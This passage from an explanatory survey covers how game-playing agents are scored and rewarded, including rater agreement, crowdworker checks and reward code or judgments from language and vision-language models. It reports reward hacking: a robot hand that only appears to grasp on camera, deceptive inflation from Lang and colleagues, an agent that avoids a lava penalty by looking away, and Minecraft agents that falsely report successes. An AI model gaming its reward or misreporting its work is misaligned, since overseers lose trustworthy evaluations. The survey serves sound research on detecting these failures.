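Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree as often as chance would predict. Chance agreement depends on how often each rater gives each answer. If both answer "draw" 80% of the time, as in 2021, and divide the rest equally between left and right, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66%. Raters who agree on 70% of pairs then have a kappa of (0.70 − 0.66)/(1 − 0.66), or 0.12, which is only slightly better than chance. If draws make up 37% of answers, as in 2022, chance agreement is only 34%, and the same 70% agreement gives a kappa of 0.55.

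A procedure that chooses pairs to improve a ranking isn't designed to measure agreement. With 17 agents and ten starting points, each BASALT task has 1,360 possible pairs of recordings, about twice the number of answers for the waterfall task. To measure kappa, a developer should deliberately repeat some pairs. Second ratings of 200 pairs would cost about $1,000 at the 2022 price and would measure a kappa of 0.55 to within about 0.1.

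Calculating kappa separately for each question makes it easier to interpret. Two attentive people should nearly always agree on whether a player made a waterfall, so a low kappa there points to careless raters or a badly worded question. A low kappa on the question of which picture is better may only mean that people have different tastes. Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between "left" and "right" as no worse than one between "left" and "draw", so developers who offer a draw option may prefer a weighted version that penalises opposite answers more.

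Kappa doesn't measure whether the raters are right. Two people who both choose whichever picture has a sunset in it will agree perfectly.

### What repeated ratings buy

When a pair has a right answer, five raters will find it by majority if at least three of them are right. Suppose each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent:

- All five are right: 0.7⁵ = 16.8%
- Exactly four are right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 36.0%
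- Exactly three are right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 30.9%

The total is 83.7%. Three raters give 78%, nine give 90% and fifteen give 95%, so each further percentage point takes more raters than the one before. The extra ratings are best used on a few hundred test pairs whose answers the developer has to trust.

The calculation fails if raters make the same mistakes. Suppose one pair in five contains something misleading, such as a fine sunset behind a poor waterfall, and every rater gets it wrong. On the other pairs each rater is right 87.5% of the time, so the average is still 70%. A majority of five is right on 98% of the ordinary pairs and none of the misleading ones, or 79% overall. A thousand raters could not get past 80%. Voting can also lower accuracy when a question misleads most raters but not all. If only 40% of people can see the right answer, a majority of five will find it 32% of the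 time.

Independent errors also matter if they reach the reward model. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) wrote programs to imitate imperfect raters on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks with known rewards. One program reversed 10% of its answers. Another answered more randomly when the two clips were close in quality, and a third gave more weight to the end of a clip. Others could declare a tie, or skip a pair if neither clip showed anything good. Agents trained with two leading algorithms, one of them PEBBLE, did fairly well with correct labels but often did badly with the raters that could give wrong ones.

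On the four-legged robot, the hardest of the walking tasks, agents learned more from raters that could declare a tie or skip a pair than from a perfect rater that always had to choose. When a rater has to choose between two equally clumsy clips, the reward model learns a difference that doesn't matter. So a "draw" button may improve training even though draws slow down a ranking.

These results come from simulated raters with one fault at a time. *RIME* (2024), a later method for learning from noisy preferences, uses the same set of simulated raters. Real people have several faults at once, and *Uni-RLHF* (2024) helps researchers study them by providing a platform for collecting several kinds of feedback and large crowdsourced datasets that others can reuse. Testing an algorithm on such data takes longer to set up than flipping 10% of labels, but the data includes errors that researchers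 did not think to simulate.

### Rewarding progress when only the result matters

Some errors come from conscientious raters who all follow the same reasonable idea. Ibarz and colleagues found this in 2018, when they trained agents on nine Atari games using human demonstrations and comparisons of 1.7-second clips. A synthetic rater compared the clips in most runs, while in others the comparisons came from contractors who were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip.

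The contractors' labels produced a better agent than the synthetic labels in one game, Beamrider, and a clearly worse one in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Breakout and Pong, where the player uses a paddle to return a ball, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the reward model learned to reward hits. The agent could then sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball on purpose, because the game restarted with an easy one. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a dangerous underground maze, the contractors marked down clips in which the character died, although the game doesn't subtract points for dying, and the agent became passive.

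To check how much of the damage came from simple mistakes, the researchers also had the synthetic rater make errors at rates similar to the contractors', whose labels they estimated were wrong between 5% and 10% of the time. These errors did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare and few comparisons are informative. Mistakes therefore explain part of the failure in that game. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors' preference for hits seems to be the better explanation, although the researchers had only one run with human labels for each game.

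Rewarding progress can also help, as it did when contractors trained the Enduro agent. It probably fails when the agent can collect the reward repeatedly without getting closer to the goal. A climber who gains a point for every metre up and loses one for every metre down can't do this, because going up and back down earns nothing. In Pong, the contractors' labels rewarded hitting the ball, and nothing in the short clips taught the reward model to subtract that reward when the agent missed the ball. Ibarz and colleagues call such traps "reward pits" because the agent gets stuck repeating the same fruitless behaviour.

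Hiring more contractors with the same instructions would only have confirmed the preference for hits. It is better to test raters first on a few pairs of clips in which progress and results conflict. In Pong, one clip could show a long rally that the agent loses and the other a single hit that wins the point. If most raters choose the rally, the developer should rewrite the instructions or lengthen the clips before paying for thousands of labels. The separate questions on the BASALT form serve a similar purpose. The winning agent in 2022 made waterfalls almost as reliably as the human players, but raters marked it well below them for its choice of location and its pictures. A single question about making a waterfall would have missed that gap.

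### Behaviour that only looks right on camera

Attentive raters who understand the goal can also be wrong because the recording leaves something out. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The agent learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth. Adding more raters would not have fixed it, because they would all have watched from the same angle.

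Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, the agent's actions affect the whole world, but the rater sees only part of it and guesses the rest. G is the true value of a trajectory, and G_obs is the value a rater would expect after seeing the recording. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model learns G_obs from the rater's choices, and the agent then learns behaviour with a high G_obs. G and G_obs are equal if the recording always shows everything that matters.

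Suppose, for example, that in BASALT's animal pen task a pen with two animals inside is worth 10 points and a pen whose animals have escaped is worth 2. Closing the gate takes time, which lowers the score by a point, so a secure pen is worth 9. An agent could film the animals inside, turn away without closing the gate, and end the recording while the animals wander off out of view. A trusting rater thinks there is a 5% chance that they have escaped and values the result at 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 = 9.6. The rater therefore prefers the open gate, and the agent learns to leave it open. A rater who put the chance of escape above 12.5% would prefer the closed gate.

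Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent's policy looks better to raters than the best possible policy does, and it leads them to overestimate it more. The term describes the effect on raters, whether or not the agent intends it. Suspicious raters cause a different problem, which the researchers call overjustification. The agent gives up some real value to avoid being underrated, for example by walking round the pen twice to show every fence post instead of doing something useful. The researchers prove that if the recording is a fixed function of what happened, the best policy under RLHF is not truly the best, and the truly best policy is not optimal under RLHF, then RLHF's policy must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, so collecting more of them would not solve the problem.

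A developer might try to correct for what raters can't see by modelling their beliefs. In a small experiment with a simulated user watching an agent install software, the researchers told the training algorithm exactly what the user believed. This led to the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, though the researchers attributed one of the three to luck. Sometimes two different sets of values would lead a person to give identical answers, and then no algorithm can tell which set the person holds. With real raters, the developer would also have to find out what each one believed.

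The problem is easier to fix in games than in most other settings, because the developer controls the camera. A recording can include an overhead view, or pictures of the village before and after the agent's visit. The instructions for BASALT's house task required the builder to finish with a short tour, turning slowly to show all the walls and the roof. The tour takes time that the agent could have spent building, but it is cheaper than hiring someone to inspect every house. Extra views also take longer to watch, so a developer might show them for only a sample of recordings and check whether raters change their minds.

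### Skimmed recordings and answers from AI

A rater who skips through a recording also sees only part of it. The BASALT house task allowed 12 minutes of play, yet workers took an average of 6.3 minutes to read the form, watch both recordings, answer nine questions and write a justification. Unless most recordings were far shorter than the limit, many workers must have skipped or sped up parts of them. Paying per form encourages this, because at $3.75 a form, a worker who takes 5.4 minutes earns $42 an hour and one who takes two minutes earns $112.

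Skimming probably produces systematic errors. People who are short of time are likely to jump to the end, where they can see the finished house but not the neighbour's wall that the agent knocked down to get the stone. An agent trained on their answers can then behave badly in the middle without being penalised. A simulated rater in *B-Pref* similarly gave more weight to the end of a clip, but the end makes up most of a one-second clip and only a small fraction of a 12-minute recording.

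A developer can ask about a specific event in the middle of the recording, such as which animal the player met first, and can log which parts of the video each worker played. The developer can also repeat a pair later with left and right swapped. A worker who chooses the same side both times either changed their mind or didn't look. These checks add little work, but workers may learn to look only for the kind of event the questions ask about.

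A newer problem is that workers can give the task description to an AI chatbot and receive a fluent, relevant paragraph about either player without watching the recordings. The BASALT workers gave their answers between November 2022 and January 2023, when ChatGPT had only just appeared and a sensible justification was fairly good evidence that a person had watched. Removing duplicates and irrelevant text worked well in 2022, but it would not catch justifications written by a chatbot.

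It is worse if the worker gives both recordings to a vision-language model, which takes video and answers in text, and submits the model's choice. The developer then pays human rates for a model's answer. If several workers use the same model, their answers will share its errors, so the majority vote will seem more reliable than it is and kappa will be misleadingly high. This does the most damage when the answers are meant to test an AI judge, because the judge may be scored against the output of a similar model. A worker who watches the recordings, makes a choice and then uses a chatbot to tidy up the English does not harm the comparison.

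Questions about specific events are a weaker defence against raters who use a model to do the task, since a model that can compare two videos can often answer questions about them too. A written justification still helps explain a choice, but it no longer proves that a person made it. For a test set, it may be worth bringing a few raters into a supervised room, or at least paying them by the hour so that they gain nothing by finishing early.

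### A crowd or a few contractors

Some developers have avoided crowds for reasons like this. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes how OpenAI researchers, who wanted high-quality data for training language models to summarise text, hired a few contractors at a flat hourly rate instead of using Mechanical Turk. A small group is easier to train. If two contractors disagree about what counts as a scenic picture, the developer can talk to both and clarify the instructions, whereas a crowdworker may answer once and never return.

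BASALT is nevertheless fairly good evidence that crowdworkers can judge long, fuzzy tasks if the developer filters their answers. The organisers found that asking workers to justify their answers helped substantially with the filtering. The final ranking put the experts at the top, the random agent at the bottom and the best AI agents in between. Researchers could measure how much the filtering contributed to this ranking by recalculating the scores with the rejected answers included, because *BEDD* lists the workers whose answers fell below its standards.

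Crowds also work faster. In 2021 the organisers finished the evaluation only about a week before the workshop where they were to present the results. The delay was partly due to new software, but also to having only eight people to watch the Minecraft gameplay. The organisers recommended allowing three months in future.

The stronger argument for a crowd applies to questions of taste. If people differ about which waterfalls are scenic, the agent should learn about that disagreement, and a small group may have unusual preferences. The average taste of eight randomly chosen people is typically 35% as far from the population's average as one person's taste is, and the average of 65 people is 12% as far. The crowd's advantage in 2022 was smaller than this because a few workers gave many of the answers. A developer can preserve more of the advantage by limiting how many pairs each person may judge.

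A larger crowd doesn't help if it leaves out the people whose opinion matters. Everyone who judged BASALT in 2022 had completed 10,000 tasks on Mechanical Turk and knew something about Minecraft. These workers may be good at noticing a badly built animal pen, but a game studio whose players are mostly children would need to ask some children which house they would like to live in.

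## Scoring play with programs

Code could have made some of the judgments that BASALT's raters made. For example, code with access to the game's state can check in a fraction of a second whether two pigs are inside a fence. A programmatic check is hand-written code that decides from the game's state or the screen whether an agent did its task. It gives the same answer every time, and once a programmer has written it, scoring a million trajectories takes no more human time than scoring one.

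### Deciding whether a task needs a judge

A developer can start by splitting the instruction into separate requirements and deciding what evidence would show whether each was met. Milani and colleagues reprint the full instructions for the BASALT tasks. One task required an animal pen that stood next to a village house, held at least two animals of one kind and no others, and had a gate. Code can count animals and find a gate, and it can measure the distance to the nearest house if the game records where the houses are. The builder also had to avoid harming the village, which is harder to check. Players could reshape the ground around a house but not damage a farm, and a program that compares the village before and after will find changed blocks in both cases.

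The house task depends more on taste. The new house had to match the style of the village, but the organisers preferred slight deviations to an exact copy. A program that measured similarity to the existing houses would give an exact copy the top score.

If it isn't clear whether a task needs a judge, the developer can write a check and look for trajectories that pass it but would annoy the person who set the task. Sometimes a few extra conditions exclude them all. If many remain after every new condition, as with scenic pictures, the task needs a judge. Even when a check looks sound, a person should watch a sample of the trajectories that passed. If 100 of them contain no failures, the share of failures among all passes is probably below 3%, because with a higher share, a sample of 100 would contain no failures less than 5% of the time.

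### Reading the game's state

Checks are easiest to write when a program can read the game's state directly. *MineExplorer* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 813 Minecraft tasks using only five types of rule. The rules check the player's position, the inventory, and the blocks and creatures in a chosen area.

| Task | Rule for success | How the rule can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mine, craft or pick up an item | The player has enough of it | The player had it at the start |
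| Kill a creature | None remains inside a box | It walked out of the box alive |
| Build something | A box contains enough of the right blocks | The player built just outside the box |
| Find something | The player is within 16 blocks and roughly facing it | A wall blocks the view |
| Reach a place | The player is inside a box | The player was only running past |

Ju and colleagues recommend boxes that extend 15 to 20 blocks in each direction to stop creatures from wandering out. Some of their recommended rules are weaker than the instruction. For a task such as holding a sword, the rule only requires the sword to be in the inventory, so an agent that never holds it also passes.

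A group of language-model agents wrote these tasks and rules, testing them in the game as they wrote. Human annotators then watched a recording of an agent attempting each task. They accepted the task if its steps were in the right order, they rated the scene at least four out of five, and every rule matched the step it was meant to detect. Of 1,039 tasks, 78% passed, compared with 44% when a single model wrote everything in one pass.

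The pass rate fell from 89% for one-step tasks to 66% for four-step tasks. If each step has an 89% chance of being sound, all four are sound 0.89⁴ = 63% of the time, so the longer tasks probably failed more often because they had more steps. These figures don't separate bad rules from bad scenes, but a developer who lets a model write checks should expect to discard some of them.

Ju and colleagues also compared the rules with human ratings of how well one model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done the tasks. The average rating was close to 4 out of 5 when every rule in a task passed, and below 3 when none did. They conclude that the rules are a reliable proxy for human judgement. That seems fair for averages, but the ratings are weaker evidence that the rules judge single trajectories correctly, since an average of 4 can include some failures that the rules missed. The annotators also compared their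 own verdicts with the rules' before giving the overall rating, which may have moved their ratings closer to the rules' results. Every task had to fit one of the five rule types, so the comparison doesn't show how well rules would work for fuzzy tasks.

If a game doesn't expose its state, developers can sometimes add code that does. *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark for game-playing models, adds JavaScript to each game for this purpose, because reading the screen or using a model as judge may add noise. Checks based on state can also be wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that in the dungeon game NetHack, the built-in test for finding a character called the Oracle accepted an Oracle that the player's character was hallucinating.

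### Reading the screen

Commercial games rarely let an outside program read their state. *SIMA 2* therefore uses three methods to score play. In research environments and Minecraft, code reads the state directly. In commercial games such as Valheim and No Man's Sky, programs use text recognition to read menus and pop-up messages, and some also use pixel colours or the agent's key presses. For tasks that neither method can easily cover, five people watch each recording.

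The earliest screen checks recorded a success as soon as the right text appeared. If the instruction was to open the map, an agent that pressed every key in turn would pass, because the word "Map" would appear for a moment. Later checks require the text to stay on screen for several seconds, on tasks where this makes sense, because an agent that stops at the map is more likely to have meant to open it.

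An agent can also finish a task without recognising that it has. Told to collect wood, it may cut one log and keep chopping, which is a nuisance to a player who wants to give the next instruction. The researchers therefore limited how much the agent could do after finishing some tasks. They also added many more chains of instructions, in which the agent must complete every step to succeed. These changes made the tests much harder, and the previous agent, SIMA 1, scored lower than it had originally.

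Both corrections treat stillness as a sign of intent, but it isn't always one. An agent that got stuck with the map open would pass, while one that opened the map, read it and closed it within a second would fail. Time limits also cause errors, because a failed check may only mean that the player was slow. Some tasks allowed only three seconds, and even experienced human players often ran out of time.

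The researchers used such checks for training as well as testing. Each training task consisted of a saved game, an instruction and a function that verified the result. To get more tasks, they ran these functions over their recordings of human play to find moments when a player had completed something, and paired each moment with a nearby saved game. They then dropped tasks that a person couldn't finish in time. Once the functions exist, old recordings can supply new training tasks without anyone judging the recordings. For tasks without such a function, the researchers used scores from Google's Gemini model.

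### Reward code written by a language model

A success check is often a poor reward on its own, because an agent that rarely succeeds has little to learn from. In *Auto MC-Reward*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained a Minecraft agent with a reward only for finding diamond ore underground. It succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, compared with 38.9% for an agent that only imitated recorded play. Developers usually add smaller rewards for progress, such as a bonus for getting closer to the target, and adjust them by trial and error, though language models can now do much of this work.

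*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write reward functions for simulated robots. GPT-4 read the simulator's code and a description of the task, then wrote 16 candidate functions, and the researchers trained a policy on each one. GPT-4 then received the best candidate, along with figures showing how each part of its reward had changed during training, and wrote 16 revisions. After five rounds, the resulting rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. When GPT-4 received only the overall task score instead of figures for each part, performance on one group of tasks fell by 28.6% on average.

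This search takes 80 training runs, and Ma and colleagues repeated it five times per task. That is practical in a fast robot simulator, but in Bleeding Edge, a console game where one training run took about a day of play, a single search would need about 80 days of machine time. The search also needs a reliable score to pick the best candidate, which a fuzzy task lacks. For such a task, Ma and colleagues suggest that a person can describe in words what is wrong with the behaviour. When they trained a simulated humanoid to run using such comments, it ran slightly slower than the version trained without them, but most of 20 people preferred it.

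The language model had more chances to get the reward wrong in Minecraft. In *Auto MC-Reward*, one copy of GPT-4 wrote the reward code and another reviewed it before training. A third read the last 32 steps of ten failed attempts and suggested changes. To keep the numbers sensible, the researchers fixed the size of the rewards at 1 for success or a disaster such as death, and 0.1 for progress. GPT-4 decided only when to give them and whether they should be positive or negative.

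The first version of the scoring program for the diamond task rewarded movement, so the agent paced back and forth. GPT-4 changed the code to reward visits to new places. The agent then kept dying in lava, so GPT-4 added a penalty for having lava in view. The agent avoided the penalty by staring at the ceiling or the floor, which also kept it from exploring. After a third revision limited how far up or down it could look, the agent learned to turn away from lava and continue searching.

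The final agent found ore in 45.2% of attempts. Without the reviewer and the analysis of failures, it succeeded in 35.1%, worse than plain imitation. The reviewer could catch errors such as a penalty for "magma" when the game calls the block "lava". But at 20 steps per second, 32 steps cover less than two seconds of play, which is too short to show that an agent has been walking in circles.

The pacing problem has a known mathematical remedy. Assign each situation s a value Φ(s), such as minus the distance to the target, and give the agent an extra reward of

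F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′, where γ is the factor by which the algorithm discounts later rewards. With γ = 1, stepping from ten blocks away to nine earns −9 − (−10) = 1, and stepping back costs 1, so pacing earns nothing. Rewards of this form, called potential-based shaping, do not change which policy is best. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, note that the reward code their language models wrote doesn't follow this form and carries no such guarantee.

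The experiments used small grid games in which an agent has to fetch keys and open doors. The generated code often gave the same small bonus repeatedly or misread the game's interface. The system warned the model when the average reward was above 0.5 but the agent succeeded less than 20% of the time. In one key-and-door game, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without added rewards and 97.6% with rewards that the model had revised after test runs.

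Revision may account for only part of the gain. Much of the gain remained when Wang and colleagues told the model about common faults without saying which one its code had. They also compared revision with a single attempt when both received the same advice from the start. Across three models and two games, none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It therefore seems sensible to list known faults in the prompt before trying a long revision loop. Generated rewards can also make agents perform worse. In a game about getting past lava, agents succeeded 64% of the time with no added reward, 38% with the model's first attempt and 54% with revised code, though results varied widely between runs.

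A game studio may prefer to give the model a narrower task. In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025) studied a racing game at Electronic Arts. The reward already had terms for things such as speed and staying on the road, and OpenAI's o3 model chose only their weights. An agent trained with o3's first choice of weights completed 12.4% of its laps. After o3 revised the weights using statistics such as average speed and the share of attempts that went off the road, the completion rate rose to 73.6%, and after five revisions it was 80.4%.

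A human expert given the same statistics reached 93.6% on the fourth revision, but the expert's next change cut the result to 26%. Keeping the best version would have avoided that loss. The expert and o3 could not watch the car, so they could not correct faults that the statistics did not show, such as ugly steering.

### Scripts and preference learning in BASALT

Programs can also play part of the game. GoUp, the team that won BASALT 2022, divided each task into parts that a programmer could script and parts that needed machine learning. A network trained on recordings of people playing moved the agent. Other networks recognised caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops, and a hand-written controller decided what to do next. To build a house, the agent ran fixed sequences of actions for the pillars, walls and doors.

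People still did the scoring. The table shows the average scores that Milani and colleagues calculated from crowdworkers' comparisons.

| Entry | Main method | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Two expert humans | – | 2.17 and 2.43 |
| GoUp | Scripts and trained detectors | 0.73 |
| UniTeam | Copying actions from similar recorded situations | 0.13 |
| Organisers' baseline | Behavioural cloning | −0.32 |
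| KAIROS | Imitation and human preferences | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Imitation and human preferences | −0.38 |
| Random agent | Random actions | −1.35 |

KAIROS trained a reward model on people's comparisons of videos, while its agent continued to imitate human demonstrations. It finished slightly below plain behavioural cloning. This is weak evidence against learning from preferences, because the organisers allowed each finalist ten hours of human feedback across all four tasks. At 5.4 minutes per comparison, that is 111 comparisons, or about 28 per task. Shorter clips would have allowed more comparisons, but still far fewer than in most experiments where preference learning worked well.

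Computing time was also limited to four days per team for all four tasks, on a Tesla K80, a graphics card from 2014. Teams spent some of their effort just getting the software to work. KABasalt's main contribution was connecting the pretrained Minecraft network to existing reinforcement learning libraries. The gap of 0.04 between KAIROS and the baseline is much smaller than the gap of more than 2 between either of them and the human players.

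GoUp's result is better evidence that scripts can work well when the programmer knows the steps in advance. The team scored 1.21 on the waterfall and 1.11 on the house, but only about 0.3 on the cave and the animal pen. Once the agent has found a good site, it can build a waterfall or a simple house with a fixed routine, whereas animals move and caves are hard to find. The team also labelled about 25,750 images by hand, which would take about 36 hours at five seconds each. A new task would need new scripts and probably new labels.

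### A goal that the game records

The four AI agents that killed Minecraft's Ender Dragon in October 2026 also played by writing programs. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four copies of Google's Gemini 4 Argon model a one-paragraph objective and no strategy. Over 27 hours and 14 minutes, the agents wrote 2,783 short programs, read the text that came back, and divided the work through the game's chat.

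Their programs controlled the game through Mineflayer, a standard software library for Minecraft bots. It supplied each player's exact position, health and inventory, the surrounding blocks, including those hidden behind rock, and the dragon's internal state. A plugin planned walking routes. The agents could order actions such as digging, crafting or attacking without pressing keys or interpreting a picture. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that playing from the screen remains much harder. They ran the experiment once, on Easy difficulty, with a model that already contained a great deal of information about Minecraft.

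The server log determined whether the agents had won, and it was more reliable than their own reports. One agent's program announced a success that hadn't happened, and the agent retracted it two minutes later. Another reported returning with twelve blaze powder, a crafting ingredient, one second after burning to death. A check based on agents' chat messages would have counted both as successes.

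### Style, care and intent

The agents died 605 times on the way to the dragon, and none of those deaths counted against them under the game's definition of winning. All four once jumped into the void within six minutes to reset a dragon that had got stuck. The instructions allowed any means within the rules of survival mode, and human players use the same shortcut. But a studio that wanted a companion for its players might not want one that dies on purpose to get from one place to another. A programmer can subtract points for deaths, but only if someone thinks of it before training begins.

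How carefully an agent plays is hard to score with a program because the agent might damage many different things. The BASALT instructions mention taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers, but only as examples. A person who sees an agent dig up the only path to the well will object without having read a rule about paths.

A check on the final result can also miss how the agent got there. In BASALT's cave task, players had to find a cave without digging down from the surface. Code that tests only whether the player is underground would pass an agent that dug a shaft. Forbidding all digging would fix that, but it would also fail an agent that found a cave and cleared a block of dirt from the entrance. A programmer could refine the rule by measuring where each hole starts and how deep it goes, but someone watching the recording would usually know at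 once whether the agent had cheated.

Style is hard to program even when the programmer has thought about it. GoUp's programmers knew that the waterfall picture was supposed to be scenic, yet raters marked their agent's pictures well below the human players'. The team had trained a detector to find mountain tops, which are a reasonable guess at a good location, but the detector could not measure whether the view was worth a picture.

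## Scoring play with language and vision-language models

A developer who can't write code to recognise a scenic picture can instead ask a vision-language model (VLM) to pick the better of two waterfall pictures, without defining "scenic" first. A text-only language model can do the same job if the game describes events in words.

Developers have used language and vision-language models as a source of reward in several ways. The methods differ in what input the model receives, how often it has to run, and how much its mistakes affect the agent.

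### Matching pictures to words

The method that takes the least compute scores play without having the model generate an answer. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of one network for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training on captioned images makes an image's embedding point in nearly the same direction as its own caption's embedding, and in a different direction from the embeddings of other captions.

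To get a reward, the developer describes the task in a sentence and computes its embedding t once. At every step, the image network computes the embedding v of the current screen. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two:

r = (v · t) / (|v| |t|)

If v is (3, 4) and t is (4, 3), the reward is 24/25, or 0.96. If t is (−4, 3), the vectors are at right angles and the reward is 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

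*MineDojo* (Fan, Wang et al., 2022) adapted CLIP to Minecraft by training a model, MineCLIP, on 640,000 short clips from narrated YouTube videos to match each clip with the words spoken over it. MineCLIP takes the agent's last 16 frames as input, so it can detect some movement. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) measured MineCLIP at 0.02 seconds per query on a gaming graphics card, compared with 0.2 to 10 seconds for VLMs that answer in words.

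Fan and colleagues tested MineCLIP on eight Minecraft tasks with animals and monsters. The agents also received a reward when the game confirmed a success. They succeeded in hunting a cow in 84% of attempts, compared with 48% for agents trained on a hand-written reward and 0.3% for agents rewarded only for success. But they succeeded in shearing a sheep in only 12% of attempts, compared with 52% for agents trained on the hand-written reward. Fan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference across the eight tasks and called the two rewards comparable. With so few tasks and results that varied so much between them, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

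Four other tasks, such as finding an ocean and laying a carpet, had no automatic check. MineCLIP's scores supplied the whole reward for these tasks and also determined whether the agent had succeeded. MineCLIP had matched human labels almost perfectly on 200 recordings of each task, but training can lead an agent to play in ways that MineCLIP scores too highly, so the 98% success rate for laying carpet would be more convincing if people had watched the trained agent.

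A similarity score measures how well a picture matches a sentence, not whether the agent has done the task. A picture of a cow matches "milk a cow" even before the agent has milked it. The score also depends on the wording. For CLIP, Chen and colleagues rewrote several goals as statements of the completed result, such as "The drawer is opened", because these suit the model's training better than instructions do.

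When Chen and colleagues retested MineCLIP on four of the animal and monster tasks, their agents succeeded in only 9% to 31% of attempts. The retest left out a step in which the original agents copied their own best-scoring play, so the results are not directly comparable. Ordinary CLIP did better than MineCLIP on three of the four tasks, although it had produced no successes on any of them in the 2022 experiments. Similarity rewards seem very sensitive to the rest of the training setup. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (2023) describes a successor, CLIP4MC, trained on a cleaner selection of the MineDojo videos. Chen and colleagues could not test it because its developers had not released the trained model.

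### Comparing messages in NetHack

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) had a language model choose the better of two moments of play, as contractors had done in the Atari experiments. They used the dungeon game NetHack. On 10% to 20% of screens, the game prints a short message, such as "The door opens."

The researchers collected screens from about 10,000 games played by an existing agent at different stages of its training. They gave Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, pairs of messages from these screens. They prompted it to summarise what it knew about NetHack, analyse the two messages, and choose one or neither. The model received only the messages, not the map or the character's state.

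A reward model then learned to predict these choices, using the Bradley–Terry formula and counting "neither" as a tie. The researchers adjusted its output r before giving it to the agent:

reward = r / N^β if r is at least ε, and 0 otherwise

N counts how often the message has appeared in the current game. With β = 1, the reward for a message falls to a third of its original value when its count reaches 3, so the agent gains little by repeatedly opening and closing the same door. The threshold ε removes low scores, which the researchers expected to be mostly noise.

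The language model does all its labelling before the agent starts training, so training for longer requires no more labels. Klissarov and colleagues never updated the reward model, even though labels usually go out of date as the agent improves. The fixed model probably worked because NetHack shows good and bad players the same set of messages.

An agent trained only on this reward got a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. The agent trained on the score hurried down the dungeon to collect points and met monsters it was too weak to fight. The other agent killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. Agents trained on both rewards got the highest score. They also reached the third and fourth levels of the dungeon in tasks where the baseline agents never succeeded. On the hardest task, finding the Oracle, they succeeded about 30% of the time, though mostly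 through a trick the researchers had not intended.

Larger versions of Llama 2 produced better agents, and adding a sentence to the prompt could change how the agents played. Telling the model to prefer agents that maximise their gold led to 106% more gold than a prompt with no guidance, and telling it to prefer combat led to 150% more kills. A request to go down the dungeon increased descents by only 17%. This is promising for tasks that are hard to define precisely, since a studio could ask for a cautious companion or a greedy one without writing new reward code.

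The main weakness of scoring play from game messages is that a message leaves out the character's situation. Hitting a monster is good if the character is healthy, but a character that is nearly dead should have run away. The method also needs a game that reports events in text, and Minecraft doesn't print a message when an agent finds a good view.

### Comparing images

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun et al., 2024) has a VLM compare images instead, so it needs no text from the game. The agent stores images as it plays. At intervals, the system draws random pairs of these images and sends them to the VLM with a description of the goal. The VLM first describes and compares the two images. It is then given its own analysis and replies 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, or −1 if it can't tell. The system discards the pairs marked −1 and fits a reward model to the rest. The remaining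 steps, including recalculating old rewards whenever the reward model changes, come from PEBBLE.

Wang and colleagues tested this on seven simulated tasks, including balancing a pole, opening a drawer and folding a cloth. They used the same prompt for every task and changed only the description of the goal. Images help with tasks like folding cloth, where reward code would have to track many points on the fabric but one picture shows whether it is folded. The researchers also asked the VLM to score single images from 0 to 1, but having it compare images produced better agents.

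Chen and colleagues applied the same idea to Minecraft. In one of their tasks, the agent has an empty bucket and must milk a cow. Suppose the first frame shows open grass with a cow far away, and the second shows the cow filling the middle of the screen. The prompt contains the goal and the question "Is the goal better achieved in Image 1 or Image 2?" The model must reply with 1 or 2, or with 0 if it is unsure or sees no difference. Suppose it replies 2.

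An untrained reward model might give both frames a score of 0, which means a 50% chance that the second is better. The reply adds a loss of 0.69, and training pushes the second frame's score up and the first frame's down. One reply has a tiny effect, but the agent will see many near and distant cows. In a test on this task, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the right label for 78% of pairs. If it picks the nearer cow in 78 of 100 similar pairs, the reward model fits those answers best when the two scores differ by

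ln(78/22) = 1.27

The scores would stay equal if the VLM picked at random, and would keep moving apart if it were always right. Random mistakes therefore weaken the reward but don't reverse it. Consistent mistakes are more harmful. If the VLM always preferred a frame with a cow in the middle, even to one with a full bucket and no cow, the agent would learn to stand and look at the cow.

Chen and colleagues collected 50 labels for every 1,000 steps of play, or 50,000 for a million steps. The reward model then scores every step, giving 20 rewards per label. A small VLM that takes 0.38 seconds per answer would produce 50,000 labels in a little over five hours, while a person who took four seconds per label, like the Atari contractors, would need about 56 hours.

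### Rewarding progress as well as position

A reward model that scores single frames has to put every situation in the game on one scale. As the agent reaches new situations, retraining shifts the scale, so the agent learns from a reward that keeps changing. Chen and colleagues ran the same expert recording through their reward model after 512,000 and 942,000 steps of training and got substantially different scores.

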